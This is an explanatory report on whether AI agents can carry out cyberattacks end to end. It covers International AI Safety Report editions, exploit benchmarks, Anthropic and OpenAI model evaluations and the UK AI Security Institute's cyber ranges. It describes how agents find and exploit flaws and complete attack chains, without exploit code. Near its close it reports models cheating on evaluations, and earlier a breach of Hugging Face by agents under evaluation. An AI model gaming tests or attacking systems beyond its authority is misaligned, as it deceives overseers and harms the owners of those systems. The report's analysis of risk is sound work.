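# Can AI agents autonomously find and exploit software vulnerabilities end to end?

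## What the question asks and how the International AI Safety Report has answered it

Breaking into a computer system usually means finding a mistake in its software and exploiting it. Security researchers, criminals and intelligence services all do this, and it takes skilled people a lot of time. AI systems can now do part of the work. Governments, AI developers and security teams want to know how much, and whether an AI system could carry out a whole intrusion without human help.

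The International AI Safety Report is a periodic review of research on general-purpose AI (AI that can do a wide variety of tasks) and its risks. It is written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. World leaders mandated it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that fully autonomous end-to-end attacks "have not been reported". Investigators have since described intrusions from July and November 2026 as run end to end by AI. How far those cases overturn the Report's judgement depends on what the judgement was based on.

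### An intrusion, step by step

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. An *exploit* is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as access or control. For example, a clinic's booking website might have a flaw that makes it reveal a staff member's login when it receives an oddly formed request. The flaw is the vulnerability, and the request is the exploit. The vulnerability may be there for years, doing no harm, before somebody works out an exploit for it.

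The flaw is a *zero-day* if the company that makes the booking program doesn't know about it and so hasn't issued a patch. It becomes an *n-day*, which early papers call a "one-day", once someone has disclosed it and, usually, the company has issued a patch. An n-day is still open on every system whose owner hasn't updated. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) recounts that Heartbleed, a famous flaw in encryption software, went on exposing systems for weeks after a patch came out. The report's glossary also uses "zero-day" for known flaws that still lack a patch. The narrower sense is more useful here because only an n-day comes with a public description that an attacker can work from.

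The intruder wants the patient records, but a staff login alone isn't enough to get them. Before getting the login, the intruder chooses this clinic and looks over its website to learn what software it runs. Afterward, the intruder has to gain wider permissions, move across the clinic's network to the machine that holds the records, and copy them out before anyone notices. These stages, from choosing the target to reaching the final goal, make up the *attack chain*.

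An *AI agent* is a language model in a loop with tools. It runs a command, reads the result, chooses its next step and repeats. An attack is *end to end* when AI carries out every stage of it. An attack has a *human in the loop* if a person directs or approves steps while it runs. Someone who only chooses the target and starts the agent is not in the loop. Testers can't let agents attack real organizations' networks, so they build *cyber ranges*, which are artificial computer networks for attack exercises and tests.

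### Four questions inside one

The phrase "end to end" runs four questions together, and a yes to one of them doesn't carry over to the next.

**Can AI find a flaw?** That depends largely on whether the AI can see the program's source code. Many tests provide the code, as the maker of the booking program could, but someone attacking the clinic from outside sees only the website. Bengio and colleagues cautioned in 2026 that results from source-code tests do not reliably transfer to settings where the attacker cannot see the code.

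**Can it exploit the flaw?** Many flaws let an attacker crash a program but do nothing more. Using a flaw to gain access takes precision, and Bengio noted in 2025 that a single wrong character in an input can make the whole approach fail.

**Can it complete every stage?** An agent that usually succeeds at each step can still fail most attempts at the full attack. Suppose the attack on the clinic takes twenty steps and the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If any mistake ends the attempt, it reaches the records in about 12% of runs, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. If it can notice a failed step and retry it once at the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the full attack succeeds about 82% of the time. These figures are invented, and real steps aren't independent (a failed try may alert the clinic). Still, an agent that recovers from its errors can complete the attack far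 more often than one that doesn't, even if the two are equally good at every single step.

**Can it do so with no human in the loop?** This is a separate question from completeness, because an agent can be autonomous without completing an attack, or the reverse. It might carry out every stage of the attack on the clinic while a person reads and approves each command, or it might run unattended all weekend but make no progress past the staff login. The share of work done by AI doesn't settle whether an attack was autonomous either, since an attack can be nine-tenths automated and still depend on a person for the rest.

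Cyberattacks have long been partly automated. In a typical ransomware attack, where criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment, people scout and break in by hand, then release malware that spreads without further help. Bengio described the entry phase as technically challenging and prone to failure. Attackers have needed judgement in this phase, so AI would change it most.

### The Report's wording, edition by edition

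Bengio's team published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, in May 2024. By then, models could do narrow tasks alone, such as hacking a highly insecure website. In one set-up, a novice gave a model some security textbooks and a target site, and the model tried different approaches until one worked. But models appeared unable to do multi-step tasks that required longer planning. The team thought progress in planning could let models carry out long operations without direct human guidance.

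The wording had changed by January 2025, when Bengio wrote that researchers had built systems that could find and exploit some vulnerabilities "on their own" and could discover an unknown one in widely used software "with human assistance". The second claim refers to Google's Big Sleep, which found a flaw in the database engine SQLite. The phrase "with human assistance" applies only to that claim; the same edition also reports that teams of AI agents found zero-days by working together, though not very complicated ones.

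On whole attacks, the January report's answer was no, because published systems had "not yet autonomously executed real-world intrusions". The report attributed this to the difficulty of the work. An intruder starts with little or no knowledge of the target's internals, has to form guesses, test them and change plan, and must solve several hard sub-problems without guidance or feedback. Test results were consistent with this explanation. In capture-the-flag challenges, where contestants exploit planted weaknesses to reach protected data, models without guidance solved nothing that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. The report also noted that such scores usually omit near misses that a human operator could easily complete, so a model that scores zero alone may still be very useful to an attacker who works with it.

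That edition was already out of date when it appeared. Writing had ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI shared test results showing that its new model, o3, performed strongly in programming and scientific reasoning. Because of these results, Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their assessments.

*International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter report between editions, followed in October 2025. The assessment changed mostly on finding flaws. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could discover and patch exploitable flaws and compete with top human teams in hacking competitions. In some cases defenders now had only days to deal with a vulnerability after its disclosure, which matters for n-days in particular. AI developers were reporting that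 criminal and state-linked groups used their models to analyse disclosed vulnerabilities and write code for hacking tools. However, AI systems still had "significant weaknesses" in carrying out full attack sequences without human guidance, and Bengio and colleagues concluded that people and AI working together were the main near-term threat. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out that November and concerns safeguards and risk management.

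In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues gave their fullest account of agents' limitations. Agents could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. So people still set the strategy, divided the operation into manageable pieces, and took over when something went wrong, while AI handled tasks like writing code and identifying targets. The closest to an exception was a campaign that an AI developer had disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people intervened at critical decision points.

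Performance was also uneven. One AI system placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved none of the challenges in PlaidCTF, a contest for professionals.

This appears to be the Report's most recent answer. *Second key update* (2025), a page that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources last revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only two Key Updates, both from 2025. The edition is based on evidence published before December 2025.

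The United Nations has also set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which released a preliminary report on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) announced the report with a warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. A first comprehensive report is due in 2027. In September the panel released a more relevant brief, on a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by agents under evaluation at OpenAI. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the breach took place "in a real system, not a laboratory". But the brief is about loss of control, meaning whether people can reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That is a different question from whether an agent can complete an intrusion, since it could do so fully under control if its owner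 wanted the intrusion.

### Three premises

The February 2026 reasoning comes down to three premises:

1. AI agents can do many of the single steps of an attack.
2. Over long sequences they lose track and fail to recover from errors.
3. No complete autonomous attack is on record.

Premises 1 and 2 concern capability, and premise 3 concerns what people have observed. The Report's summary mixes the two. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "cannot yet execute" cyberattacks autonomously, and two sentences later that nobody had reported such an attack. The claim about ability needs premise 2, because a lack of reported attacks doesn't show that AI systems are unable to carry them out.

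The evidence for the premises also varies widely in quality. By the end of 2025 there was a lot of evidence on single steps, including a competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted. Benchmark scores can mislead if a model was trained on the test questions, but it would take a great deal of such leakage to overturn premise 1.

Premise 2, about long sequences, had less evidence behind it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that most evaluations tested isolated skills rather than a full attack. They also noted reports that outside testers had drawn more cyber capability from some models than the pre-release tests had found, by improving the scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions). Some of the observed failures may therefore have been due more to the set-up than to the model. The premise was also likely to become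 outdated, because AI systems were quickly getting better at long tasks in general. Bengio and colleagues reported in October 2025 that, on one set of software and reasoning tasks, the length of task that the best systems could complete half the time had gone from 18 minutes to over 2 hours within a year, measured by how long the task takes a person.

An attack enters the public record only if somebody notices the intrusion, works out that AI ran it, and discloses that. AI developers can watch for misuse on their own services, but they can't see an attacker who runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on private machines. Bengio and colleagues listed this among the limits of current safeguards. The lack of reported autonomous attacks was therefore weak evidence that none had happened. But premise 3 is the easiest of the three to refute, because one well-documented case is enough.

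Each premise can be false while the others are true. Agents might learn to finish whole attack chains in cyber ranges before anyone uses them against a real organisation, which would make premise 2 false and leave premise 3 true. The reverse is also possible, because the Report's account of why autonomous attacks were still limited includes the word "reliably". An agent that gets lost in 99 attempts out of 100 is unreliable, but an attacker who can make a hundred attempts may still get into the clinic. That one success would put a complete autonomous attack on record, making premise 3 false, while premise 2 would still be true of a typical attempt. The incidents of July and November 2026 bear directly on premise 3. What they imply for premise 2 depends on how many attempts failed for each success, and that number can't be worked out from the report of a single successful intrusion.

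## Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it

The first premise was that AI agents can do many of the individual steps of an attack, including finding a flaw and exploiting it. Which of these two steps is easier for an agent has depended on the software and on what testers tell the agent beforehand.

### Big Sleep

Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, built an AI agent called Big Sleep with Google DeepMind. In late 2024, the team announced that the agent had found an unknown memory error in SQLite (Google Project Zero, 2024). The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

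The agent started from recent changes to SQLite's code. A developer who has fixed one mistake has often left a similar one nearby, and the team thought that looking for such variants suited language models better than an open-ended search. Researchers removed the trivial changes, gave the agent the text and description of each remaining one, and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. The agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, read code and tried inputs in a debugger. When its first test input failed because a component was missing, it built another. It eventually produced an input that crashed the program and an explanation of the cause, which the team called "almost ready to report directly". The flaw was only loosely related to the change the agent had started from.

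People chose the target, prepared the material and reported the flaw, so the January 2025 Report was right to add "with human assistance". SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard of it, before the faulty code reached an official release. The crash came from a safety check that exists only in debugging versions. The team judged that the flaw would probably be exploitable in a normal version, but described no exploit. Big Sleep showed that a flaw existed but did not gain access to anything.

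The researchers tried to rediscover the flaw by fuzzing, feeding the program huge numbers of generated inputs until one crashed it, but didn't find it in 150 hours of processor time. They still thought that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably find flaws at least as well as their agent.

Big Sleep later found a flaw in SQLite versions already in use. According to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025), the flaw affected every version before 3.50.2, and Google announced in July 2025 that it had caught it before attackers could exploit it.

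### The first exploit studies

By then, researchers at the University of Illinois had tested whether agents could exploit 15 n-days in open-source software, many of them in web applications (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). They gave an agent based on GPT-4 a terminal, a browser, web search and the public description of each flaw. With five tries per flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%. A single try worked 40% of the time. Nine other models and two open-source vulnerability scanners exploited none.

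Without the descriptions, the agent exploited one of the 15 flaws, and Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. But the agent correctly identified five of the flaws and failed to exploit four of them, so the descriptions must have helped with the exploits too.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf disputed the paper's conclusions that same month in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), describing the data set as small and made up mostly of flaws in web frameworks. The web search tool is another problem because all the flaws were public, so the agent may have found somebody else's write-up, or even a finished exploit, and followed it. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those, so it can't have memorised most of the answers, but it may still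 have looked them up.

In June 2024, the same group published *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), in which they withheld the descriptions of the flaws and made sure that the agents did not look them up. A planning agent explored each website and sent specialist agents to try particular types of attack. The agents exploited 53% of the flaws within five tries and 33% in a single try. A revised version of the paper lowered those figures to 42% and 18%, on 14 flaws.

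The flaws were already in public databases, so they were zero-days only to the agents. *AutoPentest* (2025) notes that this is an unusual use of the term. The researchers also gave each specialist agent five or six documents they had picked from the web as relevant to the vulnerability, though it isn't clear whether that means the individual flaw or its general type. Without the documents, the single-try success rate fell to about a quarter of what it had been.

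*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, March 2025) was a harder test. It set up 40 web applications with critical flaws and automatically graded agents on eight outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator or copying a protected database table. In the results section, the best score over five attempts is 13% without descriptions of the flaws and 25% with them, though the introduction gives 13% as the score with descriptions. One agent did better without the description because it went looking for flaws and found easier ones than those intended. These would still be useful to an attacker, but counting them makes the score a less accurate measure of skill with a particular flaw.

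Scores on this benchmark then rose quickly. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. That score is from the original version of the benchmark, in which auditors had found grading problems, so the exact number may not be accurate.

Later benchmarks did more to keep models from knowing the answers in advance. The 25 web flaws in *Ulysses* (2026) all became public after the tested models' training data ended, and 11 of them have no public exploit. *ZeroDayBench* went further and used 22 new flaws, which agents had to find and patch. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet do this autonomously. The best way to avoid the problem is to have an agent search real software for unknown flaws, as Google did with SQLite, but without a list of the flaws that exist, nobody can tell what the agent missed.

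### Where the 77% comes from

The best-known figure on discovery is 77%, which the 2026 Report credits to one AI system. It comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), teams built fully autonomous systems to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects. Trail of Bits (2025), a security firm whose system came second, says the rules prohibited human interaction.

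The organisers planted 70 flaws for the final in August 2025. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the seven finalists together found 54 of them, or 77%. This figure counts a flaw if any finalist found it, so it overstates what someone with only one of the systems could expect. Trail of Bits' system, for example, found 28 vulnerabilities. The pooled figure in the semifinal a year earlier was 22 of 59, or 37%. DARPA reported that the systems in the final also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, although the software's maintainers had independently found and patched one of them.

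Some summaries also say that the system ranked in the top 5% of about 400 teams. That ranking must come from a different contest, because Cybersecurity Dive counted 42 teams in the DARPA semifinal and seven in the final, and every entrant was an automated system. The ranking and the 77% describe different systems and different tasks. The ranking depends on how good the rival teams were, while the 77% is a share of known flaws.

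The DARPA contest also barely tested exploitation. Teams had the source code and scored points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed and patching it. They didn't have to take control of any system.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described a model that could often both find a vulnerability and exploit it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports about a month of testing on the model, which Anthropic had decided not to release generally.

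The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and used a one-paragraph prompt to ask the model to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies of the model at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

Anthropic counted thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws found this way. The oldest, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, would have let an attacker remotely crash machines running the operating system, which is known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

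Mythos Preview also wrote working exploits. With no human involvement after the initial request, it found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and built an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needed human guidance to exploit the same flaw. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Those exploits ran in a test harness without some of the browser's usual defences, so they would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

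Opus 4.6 had been much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, whereas Fang and colleagues concluded the opposite about GPT-4 in 2024. Both findings can be right because the models worked under different conditions. GPT-4 had to search websites from the outside for flaws that were often easy to exploit once it had a description. Opus 4.6 could read the source code, which makes flaws easier to find, but its targets were browsers and operating systems whose developers have spent years making them hard to exploit.

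Mythos Preview ran into those difficulties too. It found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. It did get from an ordinary user account on a Linux machine to full control, sometimes by combining up to four flaws. It also found a flaw in software that cloud providers use to keep customers apart, but could not build a working exploit for it.

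People chose the targets and built the set-up every time, but how much they helped after that varied. Carlini and colleagues wrote that almost all the flaws came from runs with no human help after the first prompt, as did the FreeBSD exploit. For some of the browser exploits, the model built the first stages alone, and researchers then worked with it to make the exploit more severe. Professional reviewers checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

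Those reviewers are the main check on the claim of "thousands" of flaws. They examined 198 reports, agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and were within one level in 98%. However, Anthropic hired them, and the sample is small compared with the total. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when the company published, so outsiders could check very few. For some of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints, which will later let anyone confirm that it held a given document in April, but not that the document is correct. The fixes issued by OpenBSD and the video library FFmpeg are better evidence, because the maintainers had to accept that the flaws were real.

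When the researchers asked for exploits of already patched Linux flaws, the model referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases, which again raises the worry that it relies on write-ups. Write-ups can't explain its results on the zero-days, because none existed for them.

Some people thought the claims about Mythos Preview were exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that part of the disagreement arose because some sceptics were talking about an earlier version of the model. Others compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on tests where both models were close to the maximum score, so a large difference in ability would barely show in the scores. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki (2026), placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most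 of those benchmarks involve building exploits, so the index measures discovery less well.

### From a crash to control

One of the tests that had stopped being informative was *CyberGym* (2025), which gives an agent source code and a description of a known flaw and requires it to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The best agents succeeded on about 20% of the 1,507 flaws in June 2025, and within a year Mythos Preview was close to the maximum score. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same line of work, has 920 flaws and requires agents to find, trigger and patch them. The "end-to-end" in its title refers to this sequence, which does not include an attack.

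Triggering a flaw falls far short of exploiting it, and two benchmarks published in May 2026 measure the difference. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each. The agent gets the vulnerable version and the patch, and its score depends on how far it gets between triggering the flaw and running code of its choice. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 21 of the 41. No other model did so with the standard tools, though one did it twice with proprietary software around it. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, but the benchmark's developers checked the results.

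*ExploitGym* (2026) is broader, with 898 patched flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it, and has two hours to take control of the target. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, about 17%, and GPT-5.5 on 120. Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets in total, but the benchmark doesn't count the 69 where it used a different flaw from the intended one. The main runs had some of the software's defences switched off, but *ExploitGym* reports that the models still had some success with widely used defences on.

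In November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). If the test conditions were similar to those in May, the best score nearly tripled in six months. OpenAI says the model also found 81 severe flaws in Firefox and developed 948 exploits on Linux. Only authorised security researchers can use it, according to *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026).

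Skill at finding vulnerabilities and skill at exploiting them still don't improve together in every model. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and in the company's own tests the model had improved at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests.

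### Without source code, and without expertise

Nearly all of these results depend on source code. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests agents without it, on 100 private web targets that no model can have seen in training. An agent gets no hints and must prove four successive steps to solve a target. In late November 2026 the leader, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 of the 100. This probably underestimates what AI can do, since Anthropic's Mythos models aren't on the list and partial successes earn no credit. BB Arena sells training environments of this kind, so it benefits if models look weak here. Still, 22% is far below what similar models score when they can read the code, which supports the Report's caution about generalizing from source-code tests.

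How much the person using the AI needs to know has changed abruptly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an initial study by the research institute RAND, whose participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. They had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The AI made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

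RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when processes froze.

No novices took part in this second round. RAND's researchers typed the prompts and inferred that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same. That inference seems reasonable given how little the prompts contained, though a novice might not recognise a frozen process or know when the agent had gone wrong. Not every run started from a clean system, because in one case a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

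The challenges had no defenders either. Sperisen and colleagues think such tests may soon be too easy to be useful, and that future ones need people who can notice an attack and respond. Larger tests are also becoming too easy. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest cyber range the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

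## Completing every stage of an attack in a test network

To beat a cyber range, an agent has to find and exploit flaws and then carry the attack through to its goal. The February 2026 Report's second premise was that agents can't do this reliably, because they lose track over long sequences of steps and fail to recover from errors. As the clinic example showed, a second try at each step can help a lot, and it helps even more when an attack has more steps.

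### Long chains and second tries

If an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 19% of its attempts (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 72%, nearly four times as many, though a test of single steps would barely distinguish the two.

A weaker agent that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes fewer than one attempt in a thousand if it has only one try per step. If it can try each step up to three times, all three tries fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008), so it completes each step 99.2% of the time and finishes about 77% of its attempts. That is about four times the completion rate of the agent that gets each step right 95% of the time but has only one try per step.

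The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, that the agent detects each failure, and that failing has no consequences. Real attacks don't fully meet these conditions. An agent that has misunderstood the network may make the same mistake three times, and one that treats a failed step as successful won't try it again.

Tests on small targets show the same gap between completing individual steps and completing a whole attack. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares two versions of PentestGPT, a program that uses language models for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that check a system's security), on the same three targets. The older version, which needs human involvement, completed roughly half the subtasks on machines it never solved. The newer version runs autonomously on Anthropic's Claude and completed attack chains that the older one did not.

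In *APT-Agent* (2026), an agent attacked seven services ten times each and completed the attack, including copying out data, in 59 of the 70 runs (84%). PentestGPT succeeded 19% of the time, though its human operator could do little more than copy and paste. The paper presents this gap as evidence that its agent is better at recovering from errors and adapting its commands. In the agent's only failure on one service, it kept generating the same command while trying to copy out the data.

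A June 2026 study tested 19 models against 300 controlled servers, and the highest success rate was 69.3%. Each server is a single machine, but an intruder in a company's network usually has to get through several.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The most detailed public evidence on whole networks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after release. AISI began by testing models on narrow tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year of experience. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

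AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and in May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of both trends. By then the tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which AISI estimated would each take an expert at least eight hours. But each task was a self-contained puzzle, so even a perfect score is only indirect evidence that a model could complete a whole attack.

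AISI built its cyber ranges to test whole attacks. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has no set number of steps because AISI did not plant a route for the agent to find.

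| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

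On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, and this limit makes a large difference. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these two ranges. It found that progress grew with the logarithm of the computing power used, so each doubling added about the same amount of progress, and the gains did not level off.

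Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18. If all the steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that finishes 30% of the time would complete only about 12 steps in a typical failed attempt. The failures were therefore probably due more to a few hard steps late in the chain, or to running out of tokens, than to small errors that were equally likely at every step.

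The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three, but with so few attempts the rise could be chance. It also finished Cooling Tower, which the April version had not. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that range, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) came out on 1 December. AISI built the test network over five months with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on the machines that detects and blocks attacks. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened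 cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents received only a goal, to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area.

GPT-6.2 Astra completed every stage of the attack in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 of 12 attempts, and an unrelated technical fault cut off the other. The median successful attempt took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines about a five-hour break-in refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, which cost about $50. The GPT-6.2 Astra attempts took place between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI had released the model, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

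AISI was struck that the two models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools when needed. It had not seen this in its ranges before. This behavior is nearly the opposite of the failures that Bengio and colleagues described in February. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Even that rate would be hard to reconcile with the claim that agents can't reliably complete long attacks, at least on a network where nobody responds to the attack.

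GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra looks small on narrower tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network-attack challenges, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, they scored 100% and 85%. Irregular's challenges are not the steps of Zero Energy, so these scores can't be used directly in the calculation above. Still, differences of this size on single tasks can determine whether an agent almost always or almost never completes a long attack.

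AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what the public could get from them. That distinction is less reassuring for open-weight models, which anyone can run privately. In mid-2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

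### Networks with nobody watching

The main objection to all these results is that test networks are easier to attack than real ones. AISI made this point itself in April. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for actions that would set off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

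Such ranges let an agent retry a failed step without penalty, as the earlier calculation assumed. The agent in that calculation succeeds on 80% of its tries and has three tries at each step. If every failed try also had a one in ten chance of alerting a defender who then shut the attack down, the same agent would finish about 38% of its attempts, down from 77%. Detection would hurt an agent that needs many tries far more than one that usually gets a step right the first time.

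The objection applies less to Zero Energy, which had strong security controls and automated protection on its machines. But it had no human or AI security team to investigate and respond to alerts. AISI also had to turn off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. This could make it easier to attack than a real company's network, because there is less to navigate, or harder, because there are fewer ways in.

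A more serious problem is that none of the three ranges clearly shows that an agent can get into a protected network from outside and then finish the attack. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the agent started with access to the network. In Zero Energy, AISI meant to make the agents break in, but a set-up mistake gave them more access to internal systems than intended. They still had no login details, but AISI says they were in effect in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The next version of Zero Energy will test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

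Passing a range can also overstate a model's ability, because a model that cheats may reach the goal without doing what the testers wanted to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But some features of the tests hold models back. AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could improve them.

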